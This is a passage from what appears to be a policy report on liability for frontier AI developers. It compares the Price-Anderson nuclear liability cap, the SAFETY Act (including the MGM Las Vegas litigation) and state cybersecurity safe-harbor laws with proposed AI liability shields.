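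The Three Mile Island lawsuits also raised the question of which federal rules set an operator's duty of care. Some rules set fixed limits on the radiation that could leave a plant, and another told operators to also make "every reasonable effort" to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable. The trial judge had included both in the duty. In 1995 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, decided that only the fixed limits counted, and that they displaced Pennsylvania's own standard of care. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the decision, *In re TMI* (1995), the court regarded the limits as the regulators' considered judgment about how much radiation the public could safely receive.

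This rule would have protected the operators if they had met the limits, but they had not. According to Quimbee's case brief, they conceded that radiation at the edge of the plant had exceeded the permitted level but argued that none of the excess had reached the places where the plaintiffs were. The court held that the release itself violated the operators' duty. On the same day, it ruled that the plaintiffs could seek punitive damages.

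An instrument at the fence can show whether an operator met the federal radiation limit, so both sides know the answer before trial. The other federal rule, a duty to make every reasonable effort, would have given operators much less certainty, because a plaintiff can always argue that one more precaution was reasonable. Today's AI standards are closer to the second rule. If a legislature made compliance with the NIST framework a complete defense, for example, the trial would probably still be about whether the developer's tests and thresholds were reasonable, as in a negligence case. The Third Circuit also deferred to a regulator that had studied the hazard and set the limit itself, which no agency has done for frontier AI.

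### How large the subsidy is

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide. The American Nuclear Society points out that winning a lawsuit against a bankrupt utility is worth little.

Damage from a nuclear accident can far exceed the Price-Anderson liability limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, since each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of shared payments. Congress would have to decide what to do about damage above the limit.

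Economists have studied the size of the subsidy since at least 1990. A simple way to estimate it is to multiply the yearly chance of a severe accident by the harm above the cap. If an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would be above the cap. The chance of an accident is much harder to estimate. Trout's 2025 article compares two estimates of how often a reactor's core would be seriously damaged. A 1975 government study put it at once in 20,000 years of operation, while a 1981 analysis of insurance premiums implied once in 400 years.

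Most core damage would not cause a disaster like Fukushima, as Three Mile Island showed. If one case in ten did, which is only an assumption, the subsidy would be about $370,000 a year per reactor on the government's estimate and about $18 million on the insurers'. For all 95 reactors, the range is roughly $35 million to $1.75 billion a year. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, although reactors may have become safer since. The calculation also overstates the cap's value to a utility that would go bankrupt long before paying $90 billion.

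Part of the subsidy for small reactors is explicit. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs no more than $74 million of insurance and owes no shared payments. The federal government pays for harm beyond the insurance, up to the liability cap of $560 million.

An estimate for AI would be much less certain. Reactor engineers and insurers disagreed by a factor of 50 after the industry had been running reactors for two decades. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that a frontier model causes a catastrophe. A legislature that capped AI liability would therefore not know the cap's value to developers within even a factor of 50.

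### What the cap does to safety incentives

The shared payments weaken the responsible owner's incentive to prevent accidents more than the size of the cap suggests. Suppose a safety measure would halve a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $90 billion accident at one reactor, preventing an expected $45 million of harm a year. The owner's share of the payments is at most $166 million, the same as for every other reactor, so the measure saves the owner only about $83,000 a year in expected payments. The owners of the other 94 reactors, who do not run the plant, would together save about $7.8 million a year.

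Owners have other reasons to be careful. A meltdown destroys an expensive reactor and leaves a cleanup that may cost more than the reactor did. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worried that owners could not afford such cleanups, and it now requires them to carry at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance for each site. The commission can also revoke a license.

Congress uses penalties as another substitute for liability at the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, which private contractors run. The department covers all of the contractors' liability for accidents up to $16.6 billion. In exchange, it can fine them for safety violations, and employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal penalties. A legislature could likewise shield AI developers from lawsuits but subject them to fines, provided that an agency inspected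 them closely enough to find violations.

### Whether operators police one another

Shared payments, such as the $7.8 million in the example above, may be useful because they give the other owners a reason to watch the careless one. After Three Mile Island, the industry began to police itself. It created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. It also created Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the plant owners own. A company must join INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

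INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it can also take unheeded warnings to a utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one case, after it did so, the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout's 2025 article describes the industry as an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

The evidence that shared payments caused this is weak, however. Congress added them to the Act in 1975, but Trout notes that operators formed no effective body to police themselves until the accident four years later. The shared payments may still have helped once the accident had made the danger vivid, but the simplest explanation is that every owner saw that one company's accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them. NEIL's main link to plant safety also comes from insuring the owners' own sites, which is separate from the payments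 to the public.

Trout also reports that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to keep the public from learning about the ones that happen.

Insurers probably contributed too, though it is hard to say how much. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings tend to agree with those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO. But it already insured Three Mile Island before the accident.

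### Copying the scheme for AI

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a close copy of the nuclear scheme for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above, for example, $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. Like the Price-Anderson Act, and unlike a compliance shield, the proposal would limit what a developer owes whether or not it had met a standard.

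Trout's 2025 article gives a further reason to separate the two. (Trout wrote it while working at an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering all the major developers could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low. It would want every developer to meet the standard but might resist research that raised it. A compliance shield would strengthen that motive, because each improvement to the standard would give developers another way to lose their protection. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not the developer met the standard, so it gains from any precaution that prevents harm cheaply.

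AI insurance is also scarcest for catastrophes. Trout finds that existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He therefore recommends requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of coverage for named catastrophic risks, without those exclusions. Developers could not meet the requirement by buying policies from their own subsidiaries. Trout expects that either developers would have to form a mutual insurer like NEIL or the government would have to push insurance companies into a pool like American Nuclear Insurers.

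Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such coverage for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. Trout expects that they would probably not sell coverage much above $500 million at all. A nuclear site with one reactor pays about 0.2 percent for its $500 million of coverage. Some of that difference may reflect a real difference in risk, but much of it is probably due to how little insurers know about AI risk. Nuclear insurers have decades of inspections and engineering models of how reactors fail, while AI insurers have almost no losses or court decisions to learn from.

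Even so, nuclear insurers still cover only about 3 percent of the $16.3 billion cap, and after inflation they offer little more coverage than they did in 1957. A $2 billion AI policy would cover 2 percent of a $100 billion disaster. Its main value would be that an insurer with money at stake inspects the developer. Trout uses this argument to defend insurance for the richest companies, which could pay $20 billion without it.

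It is uncertain whether insurers could do this well. Trout's review of past catastrophes finds that insurers price dangers they have identified reasonably well, but fail badly with dangers they have not thought of, such as the September 11 attacks. Insurers could at least study the danger that a model helps someone make a known pathogen, but they may not be able to study a new way for a model to escape its developer's control. Trout answers that insurers who cannot price a developer's technology can still refuse to cover the developer until it adopts particular protections, and can charge more as its operations grow.

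Licensing is the most important difference between the two industries. A reactor cannot operate until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved it, and federal inspectors can shut it down afterward. The cap and the court rulings both rest on this supervision. Trout stresses that INPO also depends on it, because the threat of regulatory action makes peer pressure effective. Frontier developers need no license, and California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Copying the cap without the supervision would benefit the industry but omit the part of the nuclear bargain that protects the public.

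Reactor accidents also happen at a known site, so investigators know whose reactor failed, can measure the radiation at its boundary and can estimate who was exposed. An AI system can cause harm in many countries at once, through users the developer has never met, and people may dispute whether the model contributed at all. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers the nuclear schemes, including the Paris Convention, useful models. Under that convention, private insurance, national funds and a group of states together provide at least €1.5 billion. But the paper warns that insurers and claimants may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". Price-Anderson depends on a clear line between nuclear and other accidents, because ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents and the special scheme covers them. If the line were unclear for AI, a victim could go unpaid while two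 insurers each argued that the other was responsible.

A shared fund would also work differently with so few companies. Under Price-Anderson, 95 reactors would contribute $15 billion in total. To raise that much, even eight developers, about the most that SB 53 covers, would each have to pay almost $1.9 billion. That would give each developer a much stronger reason to watch the others than a utility has. But AI developers compete directly for the same customers, and Trout notes that antitrust law and mutual distrust make cooperation harder for them.

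The companies might also be least able to pay when the money was due. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. If a disaster similarly led governments to halt the use of frontier models, the developers that owed shared payments would lose much of their income just as victims began filing claims.

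## The SAFETY Act and certified anti-terrorism technology

The nuclear liability cap covers every licensed reactor, whether or not its owner followed the safety rules. In 2002, Congress created a more selective protection for companies that sell security products and services, through the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act. The Department of Homeland Security examines a product before granting the protection, which applies only to claims that follow an act of terrorism. The SAFETY Act is the closest existing American model for a law that would limit an AI developer's liability for a mass-casualty event if its system had been certified.

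Congress passed the SAFETY Act to address a liability problem that followed the September 11 attacks. If a scanner missed a bomb, its maker could face claims from thousands of people, far exceeding the scanner's price. According to a Department of Homeland Security (2016) fact sheet, this risk made companies reluctant to deploy security technology in civilian settings. Some federal agencies could already promise to cover a contractor's losses, but that did not help a company selling to a city or a stadium.

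### What approval does for a seller

The Department grants protection at two levels. The lower one, called designation, limits what the seller owes victims to the amount of liability insurance the Department requires it to carry. The U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) forbids the Department to require more insurance than is available at a cost that would not "unreasonably distort" the product's price. The cap therefore depends on the cost of insurance, not on how much harm a failure could do.

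If the Department of Homeland Security requires a scanner maker to carry $100 million of insurance, victims can collect no more than that from the maker, even after a bomb that does $1 billion of harm. Under the Department's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), the cap still applies if the maker has let the insurance lapse, but victims would then have to collect the $100 million from the maker's own assets.

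Designation also bars punitive damages and interest for the period before judgment. Courts must subtract from damages whatever victims can get from other sources, such as insurance or government benefits. Victims can claim for pain or grief only if they suffered physical harm, so on the plain wording a woman whose husband died in the attack could not claim for her grief if she was unhurt.

Victims have a single claim, which they must bring in federal court. The Department reads the statute to allow this claim only against the seller, not against the stadium that bought the scanner or the supplier of a faulty part. Otherwise, the Department reasons, victims would sue the stadium, and the stadium would sue the seller to recover its losses. The Act does not limit suits against the attackers.

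The higher level, called certification, can defeat a claim entirely because it gives the seller a rebuttable presumption that the "government contractor defense" applies. Courts developed this defense for companies that build equipment for the government, such as military aircraft, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that it can bar state-law claims over defective designs. The SAFETY Act extends it to companies that sell only to private customers and write their own specifications. The Act does not list the claims that the defense bars, but the Department says they include claims of defective design and failure to warn.

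Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in submitting information to the Department. The regulations make this harder by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence of a deliberate intent to deceive. A certified seller that discovered years later that its scanner missed a new explosive, and told nobody, might keep its defense because it had not lied in its application. The Texas presumption for compliant products also allows a plaintiff to argue that the government's standard was inadequate.

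Victims would also struggle to find out whether the seller had lied. The Department treats the whole application as confidential, including the fact that a company applied, and intends to refuse public-records requests for it. A victim would probably need a court order to see it.

### What an applicant has to show

The statute's seven criteria for designation include how useful the technology is, how large the seller's potential liability is, how much danger the public would face without the technology, and whether the seller would probably keep it off the market without liability protection. The Department can weigh the criteria as it likes and can approve a product that fails some of them.

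For certification, the Department of Homeland Security must also conduct a "comprehensive review" of the design and decide whether the product will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. Much of the evidence comes from the seller, which must conduct its own safety and hazard analyses. The Department may run tests or consult outside experts, but the regulations do not require it to. In its 2006 application kit, the Department estimated that an application would take 60 to 180 hours to prepare. More recently, it has complained that a growing number of applications contain too little information for it to evaluate them.

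An approval lasts five to eight years, and the seller can apply to renew it. Expiry affects only new sales, so a scanner sold in the fourth year keeps its protection as long as somebody uses it.

During the rulemaking, several commenters asked the Department to treat compliance with certain existing standards as conclusive evidence that a product met some of the criteria. The final rule provides only that compliance "may be considered". It also allows a "block designation" for a type of technology that relies on established performance standards or defined technical characteristics. Any qualified seller of that technology can then get protection without proving its technical merits again. The Department must still evaluate the type of technology first, so a block designation is stricter than a shield that a company could claim by citing a standard the government had never reviewed.

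### Whether the Act brought more technology to market

After a slow start, companies began to use the Act more often. Nextgov's *Safety Act awards continue, although slower* (2007) reported 3 approvals in 2004, 46 in 2005, 84 in 2006 and 29 in the first eight months of 2007. According to HSToday, the Department of Homeland Security had approved more than 1,000 technologies by the program's fifteenth year, or roughly 67 a year. The program is still running, and the Department's *Approved Technologies* includes an unarmed guard service whose approval runs from February 2026 to February 2031.

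The program's thousandth approval shows that companies want the protection. HSToday treats it as evidence that the program encourages innovation, but companies might have sold the same products without protection. Stadiums, for example, would presumably hire guards anyway. The Department can also backdate protection to cover products that a company has already sold, and protection cannot have persuaded the company to make those sales. Commenters had warned that, without backdating, sellers might remove equipment and install identical replacements just to qualify. A better test would compare sales of similar products with and without approval.

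In 2006 the Department wrote that liability protection would bring in more products, but that they might be less effective on average. Without protection, companies facing heavy liability would develop only the products in greatest demand, which might be especially effective. The Department tentatively concluded that the public would still benefit from protection, although it could not put a dollar value on the benefit.

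### The Las Vegas lawsuits

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in a room at the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on the crowd at an outdoor music festival, killing 58 people and wounding hundreds. MGM Resorts International owned both the hotel and the festival grounds. The festival's guards came from Contemporary Services Corporation (CSC), which held designation and certification for its services. MGM apparently had neither. The Nevada Independent's *Liability and an obscure law* found no match for the company in the Department's database.

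In July 2018, MGM sued more than 1,000 of the victims in eight states, asking federal judges to declare that it had "no liability of any kind" to survivors or the families of the dead, according to ABC7 News' *MGM Resorts sues victims of 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas* (2018). It did not seek money from them. MGM argued that the shooting was an act of terrorism, that a certified company had provided the security, and that the Act therefore protected MGM as a "downstream user" of that company's services.

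The Department's regulations say that victims may sue the seller but not its customers or downstream users. If MGM had won, the victims could have sued only CSC over the shooting, and CSC's certification would probably have defeated many of those claims. Hundreds of people might then have had no company they could successfully sue, although the Department had never examined the hotel's security.

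One weakness in MGM's argument was that the Act defines an act of terrorism as one that "the Secretary determines" meets its requirements, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had made no such determination. Nine months after the shooting, the Department said it was still reviewing the matter. MGM answered that a judge could decide instead, but Dismas Locaria, a lawyer who specializes in the Act, told The Nevada Independent that this "probably runs afoul of the statute and regulations". The definition requires an unlawful act that causes harm in the United States and uses weapons or methods designed or intended to cause mass injury or loss. It does not require a political motive, so the Secretary might well have been able to make the finding.

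The other weakness was that many of the victims' complaints had little to do with CSC. Their lawyer, Robert Eglet, said that the hotel had ignored "red flags" while the gunman carried bags of weapons up to his room. The Act covers claims that "result or may result in loss to the Seller", and it is hard to see how a claim about the hotel's staff would cost the festival's guards anything. Robert Rabin, a tort scholar at Stanford, compared MGM to a beer vendor at a stadium with certified guards. If the vendor sold 20 beers to someone who then drove drunk and injured somebody, nobody would expect the guards' certification to protect the vendor. The ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* quotes Brian Finch, another specialist in the Act, as saying that MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle". MGM would have had a stronger argument against a claim that the guards had evacuated the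 crowd too slowly, because that claim would have concerned CSC's own service.

The victims asked a federal judge in Las Vegas to send their cases back to state court, according to Napolin Law's *Las Vegas Shooting Victims Lawyers Argue Case in Federal Court*. MGM later settled, and no court decided whether a judge can declare an act of terrorism when the Secretary has not, or whether a customer can use a seller's approval to defeat claims about the customer's own conduct. The case also left open what counts as deceiving the Department and whether the insurance cap would hold after a disaster.

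Finch called the litigation the first test of the Act in 15 years. Sellers had obtained more than 1,000 approvals without knowing how a court would interpret it. In January 2026, *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) still presented the law as a way to reduce liability for both "providers and users" of security products. A liability shield for AI developers that covered only catastrophes would probably also go untested in court for years, so it would give developers less certainty than its wording suggested.

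### What an AI law could copy

The most valuable part of the Act for AI is that a government agency examines a specific product before anyone gets protection. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* describes, for example, a desktop detector made by Leidos that finds nanogram quantities of explosives and narcotics. A reviewer can test it on samples with known amounts of explosive and count how many it misses. But the legal test is whether the product is safe "for use as intended", and most catastrophic uses of a general-purpose model are ones its developer does not intend. A model could help a terrorist make a pathogen and still pass this test, because the developer had built it to write software and answer students' questions. A reviewer of AI models would have to test for misuse and loss of control, and somebody would have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

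AI models also change more than scanners do. An early version of the SAFETY Act rules would have ended protection automatically if a seller made an unapproved change that could significantly reduce safety or effectiveness. The Department dropped this provision after sellers objected that a plaintiff could later portray any routine change as significant. Now a seller must report a change that takes the product outside the description in its approval, but the change counts as approved if the Department does not respond within 60 days. This is a reasonable compromise for a scanner with a new type of sensor, but a new version of a model might have dangerous abilities that the old one lacked, and an understaffed reviewer could extend protection to it by missing a deadline.

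Changes that customers make without the seller's consent do not affect the seller's protection. If the same rule applied to a model that anyone could download, somebody could remove the safeguards that the government had tested, and the developer would still be protected.

The Act's rules for prototypes would suit AI better. If a technology still needs testing, the Department can protect it for a limited period, normally no more than 36 months. It can restrict how customers use the technology and withdraw the protection at any time. A similar law for AI could let the government protect a developer while testing its model in limited use, and withdraw the protection if the tests went badly. Developers would get less certainty, but the public would not have to rely for decades on a judgment that the government made before anyone understood the model.

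Tying the liability cap to insurance would work badly for AI catastrophes. If the cap were the roughly $500 million that Trout expects insurers to offer, victims of a $100 billion disaster would collect half a cent for each dollar they lost. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, the SAFETY Act has no shared fund behind the insurance. Certification would make the insurance even less useful to victims, because an insurer owes nothing on a claim that a court has dismissed.

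The Act also assumes that the danger comes from someone other than the technology's seller. If a scanner misses a terrorist's bomb, the people nearby are usually about as badly off as if it had never been installed, although guards may have searched fewer bags because of it. The public therefore has good reason to want more scanners even if some fail. A general-purpose AI model that helped someone carry out an attack, however, would have added to the danger. Protecting its developer from liability might also bring the public useful products, but some of them would make attacks easier.

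The Act's definition of terrorism would probably not cover a disaster that a model caused without an attacker, for example by escaping its developer's control. The computer worm described at the start of this report, which escapes during a test, would be an accident. An AI liability shield would need its own definition of the harms it covers, preferably one that a court could apply without waiting for a cabinet secretary's decision.

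Some AI products already fit the Act as written. It covers information technology "designed, developed, modified, or procured for the specific purpose" of preventing or detecting terrorism or limiting the harm it causes. A system that looks for guns in a stadium's camera footage could qualify, and a general-purpose model adapted to detect terrorist cyberattacks perhaps could too. In either case, the Department would evaluate a tool for one defensive task, and its approval would not protect the developer when people used the underlying model for something else.

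## State safe harbors for companies that follow cybersecurity standards

Several states let a company defend itself when customers sue over stolen data by proving that it followed a recognized cybersecurity framework. These laws don't require the government to examine anything in advance, whereas under the SAFETY Act a government department examines a product before protecting its seller. Federal agencies and private standards bodies had already written the frameworks for other purposes, so the states only had to list them. A legislature could do the same for AI by listing NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

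Ohio passed the first cybersecurity safe harbor law in 2018. States want these laws to encourage good security practices even in industries that have no security rules, according to *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws that Provide Affirmative Defenses* (2024), a survey by the law firm Wilson Elser.

### Ohio's law

If hackers steal the Social Security numbers of 100,000 customers from an Ohio retailer and the customers sue for negligence, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives the retailer an affirmative defense. The retailer must prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. If it does, the negligence claim fails, however much the customers lost.

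Six general frameworks qualify. Three come from NIST: its Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from its AI framework, and two more detailed sets of security controls. The others are the federal government's security rules for cloud services, the Center for Internet Security's list of controls, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. A company can also combine them. A hospital or bank can instead qualify by reasonably conforming to all the security requirements of the federal data-security law that already governs it. The payment card industry's standard counts only if the company also follows one of the six general frameworks.

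The statute's section defining "reasonably conforms" is circular. A program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework if it "reasonably conforms to the current version" of one on the list. The section does not specify how many of a framework's controls a company can skip, and it does not require an auditor. The closest thing to a test is a list of factors for judging the program's scale, which include the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. Under these factors, a ten-person company does not need as large a security program as a bank.

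This vagueness makes the defense harder to prove. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* notes that NIST has no standard process for certifying companies, and ZwillGen, another law firm, also expects companies to have trouble showing that they qualify. The retailer would probably need expert witnesses and would have to open its security records to the customers' lawyers. It must also prove that it followed its program, and breaches often begin with a missed step, such as failing to update a server.

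Ohio's defense covers only tort claims. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University's law school, explains that customers can still sue for breach of contract or under a consumer statute. The claim must also concern a "data breach", in which someone obtains personal data and creates a material risk of identity theft or fraud. The defense therefore does not cover the kind of cyberattack most likely to kill people. For example, if a worm shut down a hospital's computers without stealing any data, the hospital could not use the defense against injured patients.

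When a standards body revises a framework, a company that relies on it has one year from publication to conform to the new version. If the company relies on several frameworks and more than one changes, the deadline is one year after the latest revision. A company whose two frameworks changed in March and December of 2027 would have until December 2028 to adopt both, which gives it 21 months to adopt the March revision.

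Ohio's law has no exception for gross negligence or for threats that the company knew about. But the company's program must be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats", and a company that ignored a serious warning may not have been following such a program. A company with a sound program could still keep its defense by arguing that postponing one repair was only a lapse in following it.

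### How other states changed the model

| State | What the company must show | What it gains | What the protection does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | A written program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | A full defense | Contract and statutory claims |
| Utah (2021) | A similar program, or its own "reasonable security program" | A full defense, including against claims of poor response or late notice | Known threats that it did not act on in time |
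| Connecticut (2021) | A written program that conforms to a listed framework | No punitive damages | Compensation; gross negligence; wilful or wanton conduct |
| Tennessee (2024) | Nothing about standards | No liability in class actions | Individual suits; gross negligence; willful and wanton misconduct |
| Texas (2025) | A qualifying program and fewer than 250 employees | No punitive damages | Compensation; larger companies |

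The Utah Code's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) does not limit the defense to tort claims. It also lets a company qualify without following an outside framework if it trains its staff, tests its procedures and adjusts them as conditions change. Utah's list of frameworks omits the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, although Wilson Elser writes that the list is the same as Ohio's.

A company in Utah loses the defense if it had "actual notice" of a threat, failed to take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. The company's own risk assessment does not count as notice, presumably so that companies are not afraid to look for weaknesses. But this also means a company can find a weakness, do nothing about it, and keep the defense when hackers exploit it. The same rule would be much more dangerous for frontier AI, because a developer's own tests are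 usually the best evidence that its model can, for example, help someone make a pathogen. A developer could learn this from its tests and release the model anyway without losing the defense.

Connecticut's safe harbor, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Miscellaneous Provisions*, bars only punitive damages, so companies can still be ordered to pay compensation. It gives companies six months to adopt a revised framework and does not apply in cases of gross negligence or wilful or wanton conduct. Punitive damages are meant for especially bad conduct, so this exception may remove the protection in most of the cases where it would have mattered.

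Tennessee's law protects companies whether or not they follow any cybersecurity standard. Wilson Elser points out that it applies only to class actions. For data breaches, this may come close to immunity, since few people would hire a lawyer over a $200 loss. The law would matter much less after a disaster that killed people, because each family's claim would be large enough to bring alone.

A small business in Texas avoids exemplary (punitive) damages if it shows that it had a qualifying cybersecurity program at the time of the breach, according to an analysis by the Texas Legislature. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) has limited this protection to companies with fewer than 250 employees since September 1, 2025. A similar limit in an AI law would exclude the largest developers, which can do the most harm and can best afford to pay for it.

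Iowa's 2023 law comes closest to tying legal protection to the size of the danger. As Wilson Elser describes it, a company must spend at least its "maximum probable loss" on security, meaning the possible damage multiplied by its probability. An AI developer with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would have to spend $100 million a year. The formula is crude because it measures spending rather than how much the spending reduces risk. It also requires a probability, which a retailer might estimate from other companies' breaches but an AI developer could only guess.

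### Whether the laws increased adoption

Supporters of compliance shields often argue that companies will adopt a standard to get the protection. State cybersecurity laws are hard to use as a test of this claim, even though Ohio's is eight years old and applies to companies of every size. The laws in Ohio and Utah do not require a company to register its program or tell the state when it raises the defense, so they produce no record of how many companies adopted a framework or used one to defeat a lawsuit.

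Wilson Elser's survey, written about six years after Ohio passed its law, describes laws in six states but cites no court decision applying any of them. This is only weak evidence that companies seldom use the defense, because the survey is short and companies can also use the defense to negotiate a cheaper settlement, which leaves no ruling. But it does mean that companies deciding whether to adopt a framework have had little guidance on what "reasonably conforms" requires.

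The Connecticut governor's office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Strengthening Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2021) mentioned the support of the state's business community for the law. Businesses evidently wanted the protection, as sellers of security technology did under the SAFETY Act, but they may have wanted it for programs they already had. Hospitals have to follow federal security rules anyway, and card companies require merchants to meet the payment card standard, so the protection may mostly reward these companies for what they were already doing.

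The defense may also be worth too little to change what companies do. Suppose a company expects one serious breach every 20 years, which would cost it $1 million in tort damages. A defense that always worked would be worth $50,000 a year, and one with even odds of success would be worth $25,000. That might persuade a company that already follows most of a framework to adopt the rest, but it would not pay for a security team. A company with customers in other states gains even less. California lets people whose data was exposed recover $100 to $750 per violation, so a breach affecting 100,000 Californians could cost $10 million to $75 million. Ohio's defense would not help against such a claim in a California court.

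A convincing study would compare companies in Ohio with similar companies in a neighboring state without a safe harbor law, before and after 2018. It would also have to separate the law's effect from pressure by insurers and large customers. Without such a study, the argument that safe harbors lead more companies to adopt security standards rests on the reasonable assumption that companies respond to rewards. The spread of these laws adds little support, because Utah and Connecticut acted within three years of Ohio, before courts had much chance to test the defense.

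The incentive could be stronger for frontier AI. For the developer with $20 billion in assets in the earlier example, a full shield would be worth up to $20 million a year, so it might well adopt a standard that cost less. But because a full shield removes the incentive to exceed the standard, wider adoption would improve safety only if the standard was better than what the developer would have done anyway.

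According to NTIA, the federal government's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy recommended safe harbors as part of new liability rules for software. Under the strategy, powerful software makers could no longer use contracts to escape liability entirely. Companies could then reduce this new liability by meeting a standard, whereas the state laws only reduce liability that already exists.

### The NIST defenses in Texas and Colorado AI law

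Two states have put similar defenses into AI laws, but neither defense protects a developer from victims' lawsuits. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems that intentionally encourage suicide, violence or crime. The state attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. In these enforcement cases, the court presumes that the company used reasonable care, and the company can also raise a defense based on NIST's guidance for generative AI.

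On the most natural reading, a company that "substantially complies" with the NIST document or another recognized framework avoids liability on that basis only if it also discovered its own violation through an internal review. A company that discovered its violation through testing or a user's complaint can also avoid liability, whether or not it followed any framework. The defense therefore rewards companies for looking for problems.

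The defense applies only to "a defendant in an action under this section", meaning the attorney general's penalty cases. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but a person injured by an AI system can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the NIST defense does not apply to that claim. Most of the bans also require intent, so a developer that carelessly caused a catastrophe would probably not have violated them.

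Two other parts of the Texas law would be risky to copy into a catastrophe statute. One protects a company from liability when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way, so it would cover a developer whose model helped a terrorist. The other bars the attorney general from seeking penalties over a system the company has not deployed, so it would cover the company whose worm escaped during a test.

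Colorado used the NIST framework in its 2024 AI Act, which covered discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using AI for these decisions had to take reasonable care, and could show it by maintaining a risk management program consistent with the framework. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so this defense did not block private suits either.

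Colorado's legislature has since abandoned the approach. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The original Act was due to start on June 30, 2026, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general said he would not enforce it.

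The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no NIST defense. Compliance "does not constitute a defense" to violations of other laws, and existing remedies remain, including product liability. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that companies lose little, because the new duties are clear enough to make a defense less necessary. Companies mostly have to notify people, correct wrong data and offer human review. Colorado gave companies more certainty by simplifying their duties, without reducing anyone's right to sue. This would be harder for catastrophic risk, because nobody can yet write an equally simple list of steps that would keep a frontier model from causing a disaster.

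### Why breaches test a standard better than catastrophes would

If a cybersecurity framework is weak, the companies that follow it will keep losing data. Suppose that 10,000 companies follow a framework that leaves each with a 3 percent yearly chance of a breach, while a better one would reduce the chance to 2 percent. The weak framework would lead to about 100 extra breaches a year, enough for insurers and standards bodies to notice. Insurers could raise premiums, and standards bodies could revise the framework. Under the state laws, companies would then have six months or a year to adopt the revision or lose their protection.

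Frontier AI would provide far less evidence than cybersecurity about whether a standard works, because developers would probably go years without a catastrophe under either a weak standard or a strong one. A legislature could therefore keep renewing a liability shield tied to a weak standard.

Insurance also limits the damage if a cybersecurity safe harbor turns out to be a mistake. Insurers can cover the cost of a typical breach, and a company with a complete defense in tort still has some reason to improve its security, because it may have to pay for the investigation, notify its customers and settle contract claims. By contrast, Trout found that existing AI insurance policies almost always exclude the kinds of event that could cause a catastrophe. Victims of an AI disaster could also lose far more than a retailer's customers lose in a data breach, and a safe harbor might leave them with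 nobody to compensate them.

Smaller AI incidents could supply some of the missing experience. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and a standards body could learn from those reports which safeguards fail. But a safeguard that stops thousands of amateurs might not stop one skilled group, so a good record on small incidents would not show that a standard could prevent a catastrophe.

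## California SB 813, from a certification shield to assessment without one

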